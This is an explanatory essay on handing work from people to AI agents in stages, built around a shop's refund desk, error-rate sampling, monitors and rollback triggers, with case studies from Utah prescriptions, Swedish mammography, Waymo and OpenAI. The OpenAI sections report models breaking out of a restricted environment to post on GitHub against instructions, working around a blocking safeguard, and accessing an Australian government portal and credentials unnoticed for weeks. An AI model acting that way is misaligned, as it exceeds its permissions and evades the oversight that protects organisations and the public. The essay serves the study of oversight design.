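| Shadow running | The clerk, without seeing the agent's decision | An error rate for each class of refund, with an upper limit the shop can accept |
| Approval of every action | The agent proposes and the clerk approves | Payments and letters that go out correctly, and a known catch rate for the clerk |
| Approval of exceptions | The agent, except for cases that a rule or the monitor sends to the clerk | Few errors among the cases that nobody sent to the clerk |
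| Checks on samples | The agent; the clerk reads a random sample afterwards | None, but the error rate in the sample has to stay within the limit |

When the clerk and the agent disagree during shadow running, the head of customer service judges which was right, ideally without knowing who made which decision. The head should also judge a sample of the cases where they agreed, since a good forgery may have fooled both.

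Suppose a month of this confirms the earlier estimates. The agent makes about 172 errors in 4,900 photograph claims, so the shop can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 4.0%. Reviewing these claims would pay for itself only if the error rate were above 9.5%, so the agent can move to the next stage for them. The agent also makes ten errors in 200 large refunds, so its true error rate there is almost certainly above 2.7%. Reviewing large refunds pays for itself at any error rate above 0.5%, so the clerk should keep reviewing them.

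Shadow running saves no money, because the shop pays for both the clerk and the agent. It also can't show what happens after a decision, such as whether the payment goes through or how customers react to the agent's letters. The shop can test those things by having the clerk approve every action, so that the clerk can still stop each refund.

A high approval rate in the second stage can't replace shadow running, because it may reflect an inattentive clerk as easily as an accurate agent.

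For the third stage, software could pick a tenth of the ordinary refunds at random and let them skip approval. At the expected rate, about 12 errors a month would get past the monitor, at a cost of $490. If losses or complaints are higher than among the other refunds, the shop finds out while nine-tenths of ordinary refunds still go through approval. The choice has to be random because, if the shop started with the easiest refunds, good results would be little evidence about the rest.

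The shop may never want the fourth stage for refunds. Even for returned goods, where the agent makes few errors, the monitor's alerts let the clerk prevent up to $880 of losses a month for about $106 of the clerk's time. The fourth stage is better suited to the emails that tell customers the outcome, because a mistake in one costs $2. Each action class can therefore stop at a different stage.

### A four-stage model without numbers

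*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* sets out four stages for agents in general:

1. **Assisted agents:** people decide, and the AI recommends.
2. **Collaborative agents:** people and AI share the decisions and the work.
3. **Supervised autonomy:** the agent works independently in a restricted setting, and people review what it does.
4. **Full autonomy with human governance:** the agent works independently, and people oversee it through policy and audits.

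Under the paper's rule, people should step back only on the basis of "measurable improvements, not assumption". This rules out removing the clerk because a new model did well in a demonstration. But the paper gives no error rate, number of cases or length of trial to justify moving from one stage to the next. A company could therefore claim to have followed the rule if its agent's accuracy had improved from 80% to 85%.

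Improvement is also an odd thing to measure, because an agent can improve a great deal and still be too unreliable to pay refunds. Another may be reliable enough from its first day and never get better. The shop needs to know whether the agent's current error rate is below a limit.

A later version by Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, renames the last stage "governed autonomy". It adds approval thresholds, rules for passing cases to people and ways to roll back an action, but leaves organisations to choose the values. Its worked example is an agent that answers customers' emails, which Cheng and colleagues describe as an illustration, not an evaluation.

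Other researchers doubt that one ladder can describe a whole organisation. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence. Two of the researchers had published their own five-level ladder, but the interviews persuaded them that it hid more than it revealed. In one government ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI daily while officials were still writing the policies for it. The ministry would rank high on a ladder of use but low on a ladder of governance.

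Bosch and colleagues propose that an agent's authority should match the checks, containment and staff skills around it, and that a higher level of authority is not inherently better. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. It fits the refund desk, where the shop keeps large refunds at the second stage based on its numbers. The handover can be complete without moving those refunds to a later stage.

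### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting a chatbot run by Doctronic, a health technology company, renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. State law reserves this job for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules to test a product.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks a national pharmacy database, then asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

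The plan is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. The last column below shows the result of the 3/n rule if doctors find no errors.

| Phase in the signed agreement | What doctors review | Highest error rate that clean results leave possible |
|---|---|---|
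| One: first 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| Two: next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | 0.24% for phases one and two together |
| Three: everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Depends on the number of renewals |

The signed agreement set the first threshold at 250 patients in total, as Mello's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports. The state has since changed the terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cited a report that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which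 matches the current terms but not the original ones.

The change is an improvement. Doctronic's list had about 190 drugs, so 250 patients would have averaged little more than one case per drug. Good results for allergy tablets could have helped blood thinners advance to the next phase. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

Still, 250 renewals without an error are too few to rule out an error rate of 1.2% in each group of medicines, which would mean 120 wrong renewals in every 10,000. The original wording was even weaker because it counted patients instead of renewals. If the system passed 28% of patients to a doctor, as it did in the first months, 250 patients would yield only about 180 renewals to check. Even if all of those were correct, the error rate could be as high as 1.7%.

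According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

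The second doctor reviewed only the disagreements, not the renewals that the first had approved, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If 3% of renewals were accepted by neither doctor, a batch of 250 would contain seven or eight doubtful ones, and the upper limit on the error rate would be between 5% and 6%.

Some of those disagreements may have been harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements as minor to moderate at most, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of the measurements of them for later phases.

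Some errors also stay hidden when the doctor and the machine agree, because the doctors judged the renewals on the information that the system had collected. If a patient taking a blood thinner didn't mention a new stomach ulcer, both could approve the renewal, and the harm might appear weeks later. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

Doctors thought the system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might well help patients, but it would create a different system, and the riskiest of its new approvals would be cases that the old one would have sent to a doctor. The count of 250 should start again after such a change.

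The office says lighter review usually depends on a numeric rate of agreement with clinicians. The signed agreement lists such rates among its benchmarks but sets no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell which result would have stopped the move to the next phase. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review all of them. If doctors checked only 100 of the next 1,000 patients and found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 0.9%, nearly four times the limit under the signed agreement.

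The third phase gives weaker protection. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets 1% wrong. A doctor who reads a random 5% of the renewals has a 60% chance of seeing no errors that month.

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for an immediate suspension. The board (2026) argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. Its chair, Alan Smith, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that he often finds a patient's medical situation has changed after six months.

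The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every refill. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it can't justify the second, in which the prescription goes out before a doctor has seen it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to this shift from continuous to occasional human review. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

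Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The company's main evidence then was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's diagnoses matched the doctors' in about 80% of cases. But diagnosing a new illness is a different task from renewing a prescription. Shadow running, in which doctors decide the same refill requests without seeing the system's recommendations, would have supplied the missing evidence.

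Doctors are also less accountable for these renewals. Under the signed agreement, Utah's licensing division won't enforce several conduct rules against a doctor who relies on the AI and lets a renewal go out under their name without any contact with the patient. A licensed doctor's name still appears on every prescription, and patients can still sue.

The pilot was still in its first phase in the summer of 2026, although Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The original term ends in October 2026, and the state would have to approve any extension. Utah has shown how to design a staged handover, but the outcome is not yet known.

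### One radiologist instead of two in Sweden

The MASAI trial measured the outcomes of using AI in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest.

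The researchers had decided in advance that, after about 80,000 women had taken part, screening with AI had to be finding more than three cancers per 1,000 women. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *The Lancet Oncology*, reported 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 with double reading. Hernström and colleagues (2025) and Gommers and colleagues (2026) then published the full results.

| | AI support | Double reading |
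|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next scheduled one. They matter most here because they include the cancers that screening missed, which a count of agreements between readers would leave out. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI support if the results ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which they did. The confidence interval is too wide to show that AI reduced the rate.

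Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Some of the additional cancers were at a very early stage and might never have harmed the women who had them. The trial used one AI product in one part of Sweden, with mostly experienced radiologists, so other clinics might get different results.

The trial is strong evidence for replacing the second reader in most cases, but it provides no evidence for removing the first, because a radiologist still looked at every scan. Its design suits the shop well, though, because it compared whole arrangements of people and software as they worked in practice, including any tendency of the radiologists to trust the score too much.

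### Taking the driver out of the robotaxi

Cheng and colleagues model staged autonomy on self-driving cars. In their account, drivers first kept their hands on the wheel, then could briefly let the car drive itself while they watched the road, and finally gave up control as the technology matured. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as a Google project, took a different path. Reuters reported in 2017 that it had abandoned a system that asked drivers to take over in difficult moments, because tests around 2013 had shown people napping and using their phones at speed. Waymo kept trained safety drivers for its tests and aimed to remove the driver altogether.

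Waymo published *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall and colleagues, 2020) in October 2020, as it opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix. The paper covers just over six million miles of automated driving, all but 65,000 of them with a safety driver at the wheel. The cars made contact with another vehicle, person or object 18 times. Whenever a safety driver had taken over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise, and these simulations added 29 contacts.

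The shop can borrow this idea. Each time the clerk overrides the agent, the shop should record what the agent's decision would have cost. Otherwise the agent will look safer than it is, because a good clerk stops its mistakes before they cause losses.

Six million miles were too few to show that the cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that this would take 275 million miles without a death, which is the 3/n rule applied to a rate of about one death per 100 million miles. Waymo relied instead on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) describes the evidence for that argument, which includes simulation, closed-track tests and hazard analysis. Waymo both wrote the argument and judged it, so the public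 had to trust the company to do both properly.

The outcomes since then support the decision. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They estimated that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion about fatality rates, even over that many miles. The researchers work for Waymo, but companies must report serious-injury crashes to the US regulator, so outsiders can check much of the comparison.

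Good averages can hide a repeated error. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses in Texas. The problem had persisted through tens of millions of driverless miles because the cars rarely encounter stopped school buses, and a near miss with a child doesn't appear in crash statistics.

Waymo's remote staff also still help the cars. In an unclear situation, such as a blocked street, a car can send them a question, and they answer or suggest a route. The car stays in control of the driving and can reject the suggestion. Remote staff don't watch every trip and couldn't brake in time to prevent a crash, so they handle only exceptions.

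That arrangement depends on exceptions arriving a few at a time. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights at once. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation first. The requests piled up, and some cars stopped in traffic while waiting. A shop could have the same problem if a courier's tracking system failed and the agent passed 2,000 refunds to the clerk in a day, which would take 100 hours at three minutes each.

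### What carries over to general-purpose agents

All three systems repeat a narrow task. One scores mammograms, and Doctronic's either renews a listed drug or passes the case on. Driving is more varied, but Waymo restricts its cars to mapped areas, and everyone agrees that a crash is a failure. An office worker's general-purpose agent, by contrast, might book a flight, reorganise a shared folder and negotiate with a supplier in the same week. It may never handle 250 similar cases, and people may disagree about whether it negotiated well.

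An organisation can still hand over the tasks that repeat. If the agent files 500 expense claims a month, that task can move through all four stages while a human still approves every action in supplier negotiations. For rare tasks, the organisation has to rely on limiting what the agent can do and being able to reverse it, because it will never collect enough cases for a statistical argument. The handover is therefore slower and more piecemeal than vendors suggest when they talk of an "autonomous employee".

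Model changes are the harder problem. The MASAI researchers enrolled their first participants in April 2021 and published the interval cancer results in January 2026, nearly five years later. They could wait because they were testing one fixed system. When an agent gets a new model every few months, the company can gather enough evidence on each model before the next one arrives only if errors show quickly, as a duplicate payment does, or if it can replay old cases.

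Waymo also changes its software often and tests new versions in simulations based on recorded drives. Replaying old cases works less well for an agent's long tasks, because the new version may ask a supplier a question that the old one never asked.

Shadow running can fill part of the gap. The shop can keep the old version deciding refunds while the new version decides the same ones without effect, and have the clerk judge only the cases where they differ. If the two versions disagree on 3% of ordinary refunds, the clerk will have about 70 cases to judge in a week, which takes three and a half hours. The comparison won't reveal errors that both versions make, but it will show whether the new version adds errors, and the shop already knows from earlier tests roughly how many the old version makes.

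## Deciding when to put the human back

The shop tested one version of its agent, with one set of permissions, on requests from a few months. Its decision to let the agent pay ordinary refunds is justified only while the agent, its permissions and the requests stay roughly the same.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* treats an agent as a combination of four parts: the model, the harness around it, the environment it acts in, and the person or institution that gives it authority. A test result applies to the whole combination, so changing any part can make the result outdated.

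A new model version is an obvious reason to put the human back, but changes to the harness are easier to overlook. For example, if the shop starts letting the agent offer vouchers, the nightly cap on card payments may not cover them, and nobody has tested how often the agent gives a voucher to the wrong customer.

An input can change its meaning while looking the same. If the warehouse starts scanning returned parcels before anyone opens them, the agent receives the same confirmation as before, but it no longer proves that the box contains a kettle. Returns, which had the fewest errors, then become easy to fake.

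A rise in volume can cause trouble even if the agent stays as accurate. If requests double after Christmas, the monitor will raise about 340 alerts a month instead of 170, and the clerk will need 17 hours to read them. An average night's refunds will be worth about $26,000, so the $15,000 cap will block legitimate refunds and somebody will want to raise it in a hurry. The operations director may also leave, and a successor won't have agreed to the roughly 122 wrong decisions a month that the director accepted.

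*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes where a failure appears from where its cause entered the system. An error in live use may come from permissions granted months earlier, or from a website or tool that has changed since. When errors rise, the shop should check what has changed recently before it blames the model. It should also set an expiry date on the agent's approval to act without a human, perhaps six months after the last full test, because nobody will notice every change.

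### Triggers to set in advance

It is hard to decide during a problem whether it is serious enough to bring the clerk back. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Signals are much clearer in hindsight, which is a good reason to agree beforehand which ones require action.

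Each trigger needs a measure, an owner who may act on it, and a safe state, meaning the restricted way of working that the agent falls back to. The refund desk might use these:

| Trigger | Measure | Owner | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Any change of version | Head of customer service | The old version decides while the new one runs in shadow |
| New tool or permission | Any change to the agent's commands or login | Operations director | The new tool stays off until the shop has tested it |
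| More errors on photograph claims | Eight or more in a monthly sample of 196 | Supervisor | The clerk approves photograph claims |
| Monitor stops working | No results for an hour | Supervisor | Payments stay on hold |
| Rise in volume | More alerts than the clerk can read in a day | Supervisor | Flagged payments stay frozen and new requests wait |
| Action outside the limits | One case | Anyone on shift | The agent can only write drafts |
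| Expiry | Six months since the last full test | Operations director | The clerk approves photograph claims until the shop repeats the test |

The owner of a trigger shouldn't have a strong reason to ignore it. If the shop judges the head of customer service by the length of the queue, someone else should decide whether there are enough errors to justify slowing the queue down.

The shop also needs enough staff for its safe states. Approving all 9,800 ordinary refunds takes 490 hours a month, or about three full-time jobs. If the shop has cut those jobs, it can't go back to approving everything at short notice. Photograph claims alone take about eight hours a day, so one trained person could cover them each day. Stopping the agent completely is acceptable for refunds, which can wait a day or two, but it isn't safe everywhere. Waymo's cars, for example, stopped in traffic to wait for help.

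### How many refunds to check

The error trigger depends on someone checking a random sample of the agent's decisions. The sample should include decisions the monitor has flagged, so that it measures the agent's performance without the monitor. In the table below, the clerk catches 60% of the errors in the sample, as before, and each check costs $1.50.

| | Check 2% | Check 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds checked per month | 196 | 980 |
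| Monthly cost | $294 | $1,470 |
| Errors found if the agent's error rate is 2% | 2.4 | 12 |
| Errors found if it is 4% | 4.7 | 24 |
| Number of errors that sets off the alarm | 5 | 17 |
| Chance of an alarm in a month at 2% | 9% | 9% |
| Chance of an alarm in a month at 4% | 51% | 93% |

With the small sample, 2.4 and 4.7 expected errors a month are too close to tell apart quickly. Five errors in a month could easily be bad luck, and the shop could see only three even if the error rate had doubled. It would need five months of small samples to collect as much evidence as one month of the large sample.

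Still, the large sample isn't worth running all the time. If the error rate doubled and the monitor kept catching the same share of errors, the shop would lose about $4,900 more a month. With the large sample, the shop would find out about 0.9 months sooner on average, saving roughly $4,400. But the large sample costs $1,176 more every month, so it would pay for itself only if the error rate doubled about every four months. A sensible compromise is to check 10% in the month after a known change and 2% the rest of the time.

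A doubled error rate is a reason to look for the cause, but not to bring back approvals for every ordinary refund, which would pay for themselves only at an error rate of about 10.6%. For photograph claims, the break-even rate is 9.5%, and the shop can watch for it without spending more. If it uses all 196 checks on these claims, the clerk should find about four errors at the current rate of 3.5% and eleven at 9.5%. An alarm set at eight errors would go off in 87% of months at the higher rate and 6% at the current one. The shop would still need to check a few returned goods, in case something like the warehouse scan has changed.

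All these figures assume the clerk's catch rate stays the same. If the agent's error rate doubled to 4% while the clerk's catch rate fell from 60% to 30%, the clerk would find as many errors in the sample as before, and the shop would not notice either change. The shop therefore has to keep planting errors in the sample to measure the clerk's catch rate.

### How OpenAI paused a long-running agent

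OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of its staff access to a model that was designed to work without supervision for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company then paused that access and later restored some of it.

Before letting staff use the model, OpenAI tested it with evaluations suited to models that work for shorter periods. Its controls dealt with one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. This had seemed adequate with earlier models, which usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction.

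The new model often kept trying. In one test, it found a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the result only in the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a way out of its restricted environment and posted the result on GitHub.

OpenAI quickly closed the post, but this didn't undo the disclosure because other participants had already read it and used the method in their own entries. The harm was presumably small in this case, but disclosing a customer database would have been just as irreversible.

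In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions. It tried to obtain them, and when a safeguard blocked it, it worked around the safeguard. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence. Even an alert reviewer can miss the problem when approving actions one by one.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use and made four changes:

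- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because models had been getting worse at this as a task went on.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user then looks at what happened and can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

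OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that all the ones they missed were of low severity. It restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This is a good example of how to reverse a decision. OpenAI kept the first deployment small, paused it after failures, and tested its changes on the situations that had gone wrong. The account is much weaker as evidence that the new arrangement is safe, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays or the catch rate, and it acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat the same behaviour in a replay. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop if it hadn't timed out. A failed command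 can be harmless by luck, so the shop should grade such cases by what would have happened if the command had succeeded.

OpenAI also says it has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often. If permission to act without a human expires when the monitor changes, then what the monitor misses should be checked again after each adjustment.

### Finding out months later

OpenAI could pause that model because people were watching it. Another of its internal models entered an Australian government system in June 2026, and nobody at the company knew until August.

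OpenAI had given the model a research question about public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was experimental and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed individual medical records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages presented to Australia's parliament to reconstruct what followed.

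| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

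Logs allow an investigation, but they work as monitoring only if someone or something reads them in time. The model's activity was in OpenAI's logs all along, and OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of billions of earlier runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Services Australia hadn't noticed either, and that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. The same article puts the cost of the review at more than $500,000 a day.

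More than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew anything. Another 29 days passed because, according to Kwon, the company wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. The extra time didn't guarantee an accurate account. In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its later statement, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

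Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies affected organisations even when it has only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said OpenAI monitors models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to alert New South Wales to a more recent incident within 48 hours. That would be a big improvement on 83 days, though it is the company's own account of one case.

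The incident happened in training and evaluation, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent in ordinary use would do the same. It is more useful as a warning that a company may not notice promptly what its agent is doing. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that AI companies have largely not known in real time what their agents were doing in such incidents. If the shop took 54 days to notice a fault, its agent would decide about 17,000 more ordinary refunds in the meantime. Each trigger should therefore come with a deadline for telling the people affected and a named contact who will read the message.

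### When the clerk is out of practice

Putting a human back works only if that person can still do the job. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", which Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what it is doing. Yet they have to take over when it fails, which is usually when the work is hardest.

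A person brought back at that point lacks both skill, which fades over months, and an understanding of the current situation, which even an expert can lack after an hour away. Bainbridge noted that operators in industrial control rooms would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A clerk called in because of a wave of fraud would need similar preparation, such as reviewing the last fifty paid claims and a list of recent changes.

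Some evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish clinics that had begun using it to point out such growths. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the 19 doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

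These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result is worrying. But nobody assigned the patients or the periods at random. The clinics also did far more colonoscopies in the later period, 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI switched on, they found growths in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the AI arrived. Something other than lost skill, such as a different mix of patients, may therefore explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off.

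Mitchell and colleagues cite other signs of weaker skills and judgement among people who use AI heavily, and warn that beginners may never build the skills at all. That may become the shop's bigger problem, because a clerk hired next year won't have decided thousands of ordinary refunds and so won't know what a normal one looks like.

Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to preserve reviewers' skills. The shop can do much of this through its monthly sample. Each week, the clerk could decide 20 of the requests without seeing the agent's answer. At three minutes each, this would take an hour and give the shop an estimate of the agent's errors that is free of automation bias. Adding a few old fraud cases would give the clerk practice with problems that rarely come up by chance.

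The shop should also time the clerk during the drill, to find out before a wave of fraud how long approving the photograph claims would take. If someone who used to decide 20 requests an hour now manages 12, the work would take more than 13 hours a day instead of eight.

### Stepping in without stopping everything

People are less likely to step in if the only control is an off-switch. A clerk who suspects a problem with one brand of kettle may hesitate to halt 327 refunds a day over it.

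*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes that designers build in temporary interventions, after which the automated process resumes. In one of its examples, the driver of a self-parking car might pause it while a group of small children passes, briefly take the wheel to avoid the ground around a tree, or tell it to turn earlier than usual this once.

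He applies the same idea to decisions about individual cases, which is closer to the refund desk:

| Kind of intervention | What the clerk could do |
|---|---|
| Reject or pause | Hold all claims for one brand of kettle until the manufacturer replies |
| Take over | Decide one customer's claim by hand |
| Change a rule for a limited time | Accept claims for a recalled kettle without a photograph for two weeks |
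| Explore | Apply the changed rule to last month's claims and see which decisions differ |

The last kind also helps with skill, because the clerk learns how the agent reacts. In Herrmann's example from industry, a plant operator who has a spare pump ready ignores a warning that a pump is about to fail, to find out how reliable the warnings are.

For these interventions to work, the clerk needs to see which refunds a change will affect and be able to cancel the change. The software also has to finish steps that belong together before it pauses. Otherwise, the agent could promise a customer a refund and stop before paying it.

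Herrmann wants interventions to end automatically, so that nobody forgets to switch the system back. That suits the recalled kettle, but it would be dangerous after a trigger. The agent might start paying photograph claims again on Friday evening before anyone had found out how the fraud worked, so a named person should have to restart it. OpenAI's new monitor similarly pauses the session until the user has looked at it.

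Herrmann's chapter is a design argument built on examples, and it doesn't measure whether people intervene better with such controls. He suggests that interventions should be exceptions, and that the organisation should change or replace the system if people have to step in repeatedly. The shop could count the clerk's interventions each month and treat a steady rise as one more trigger.
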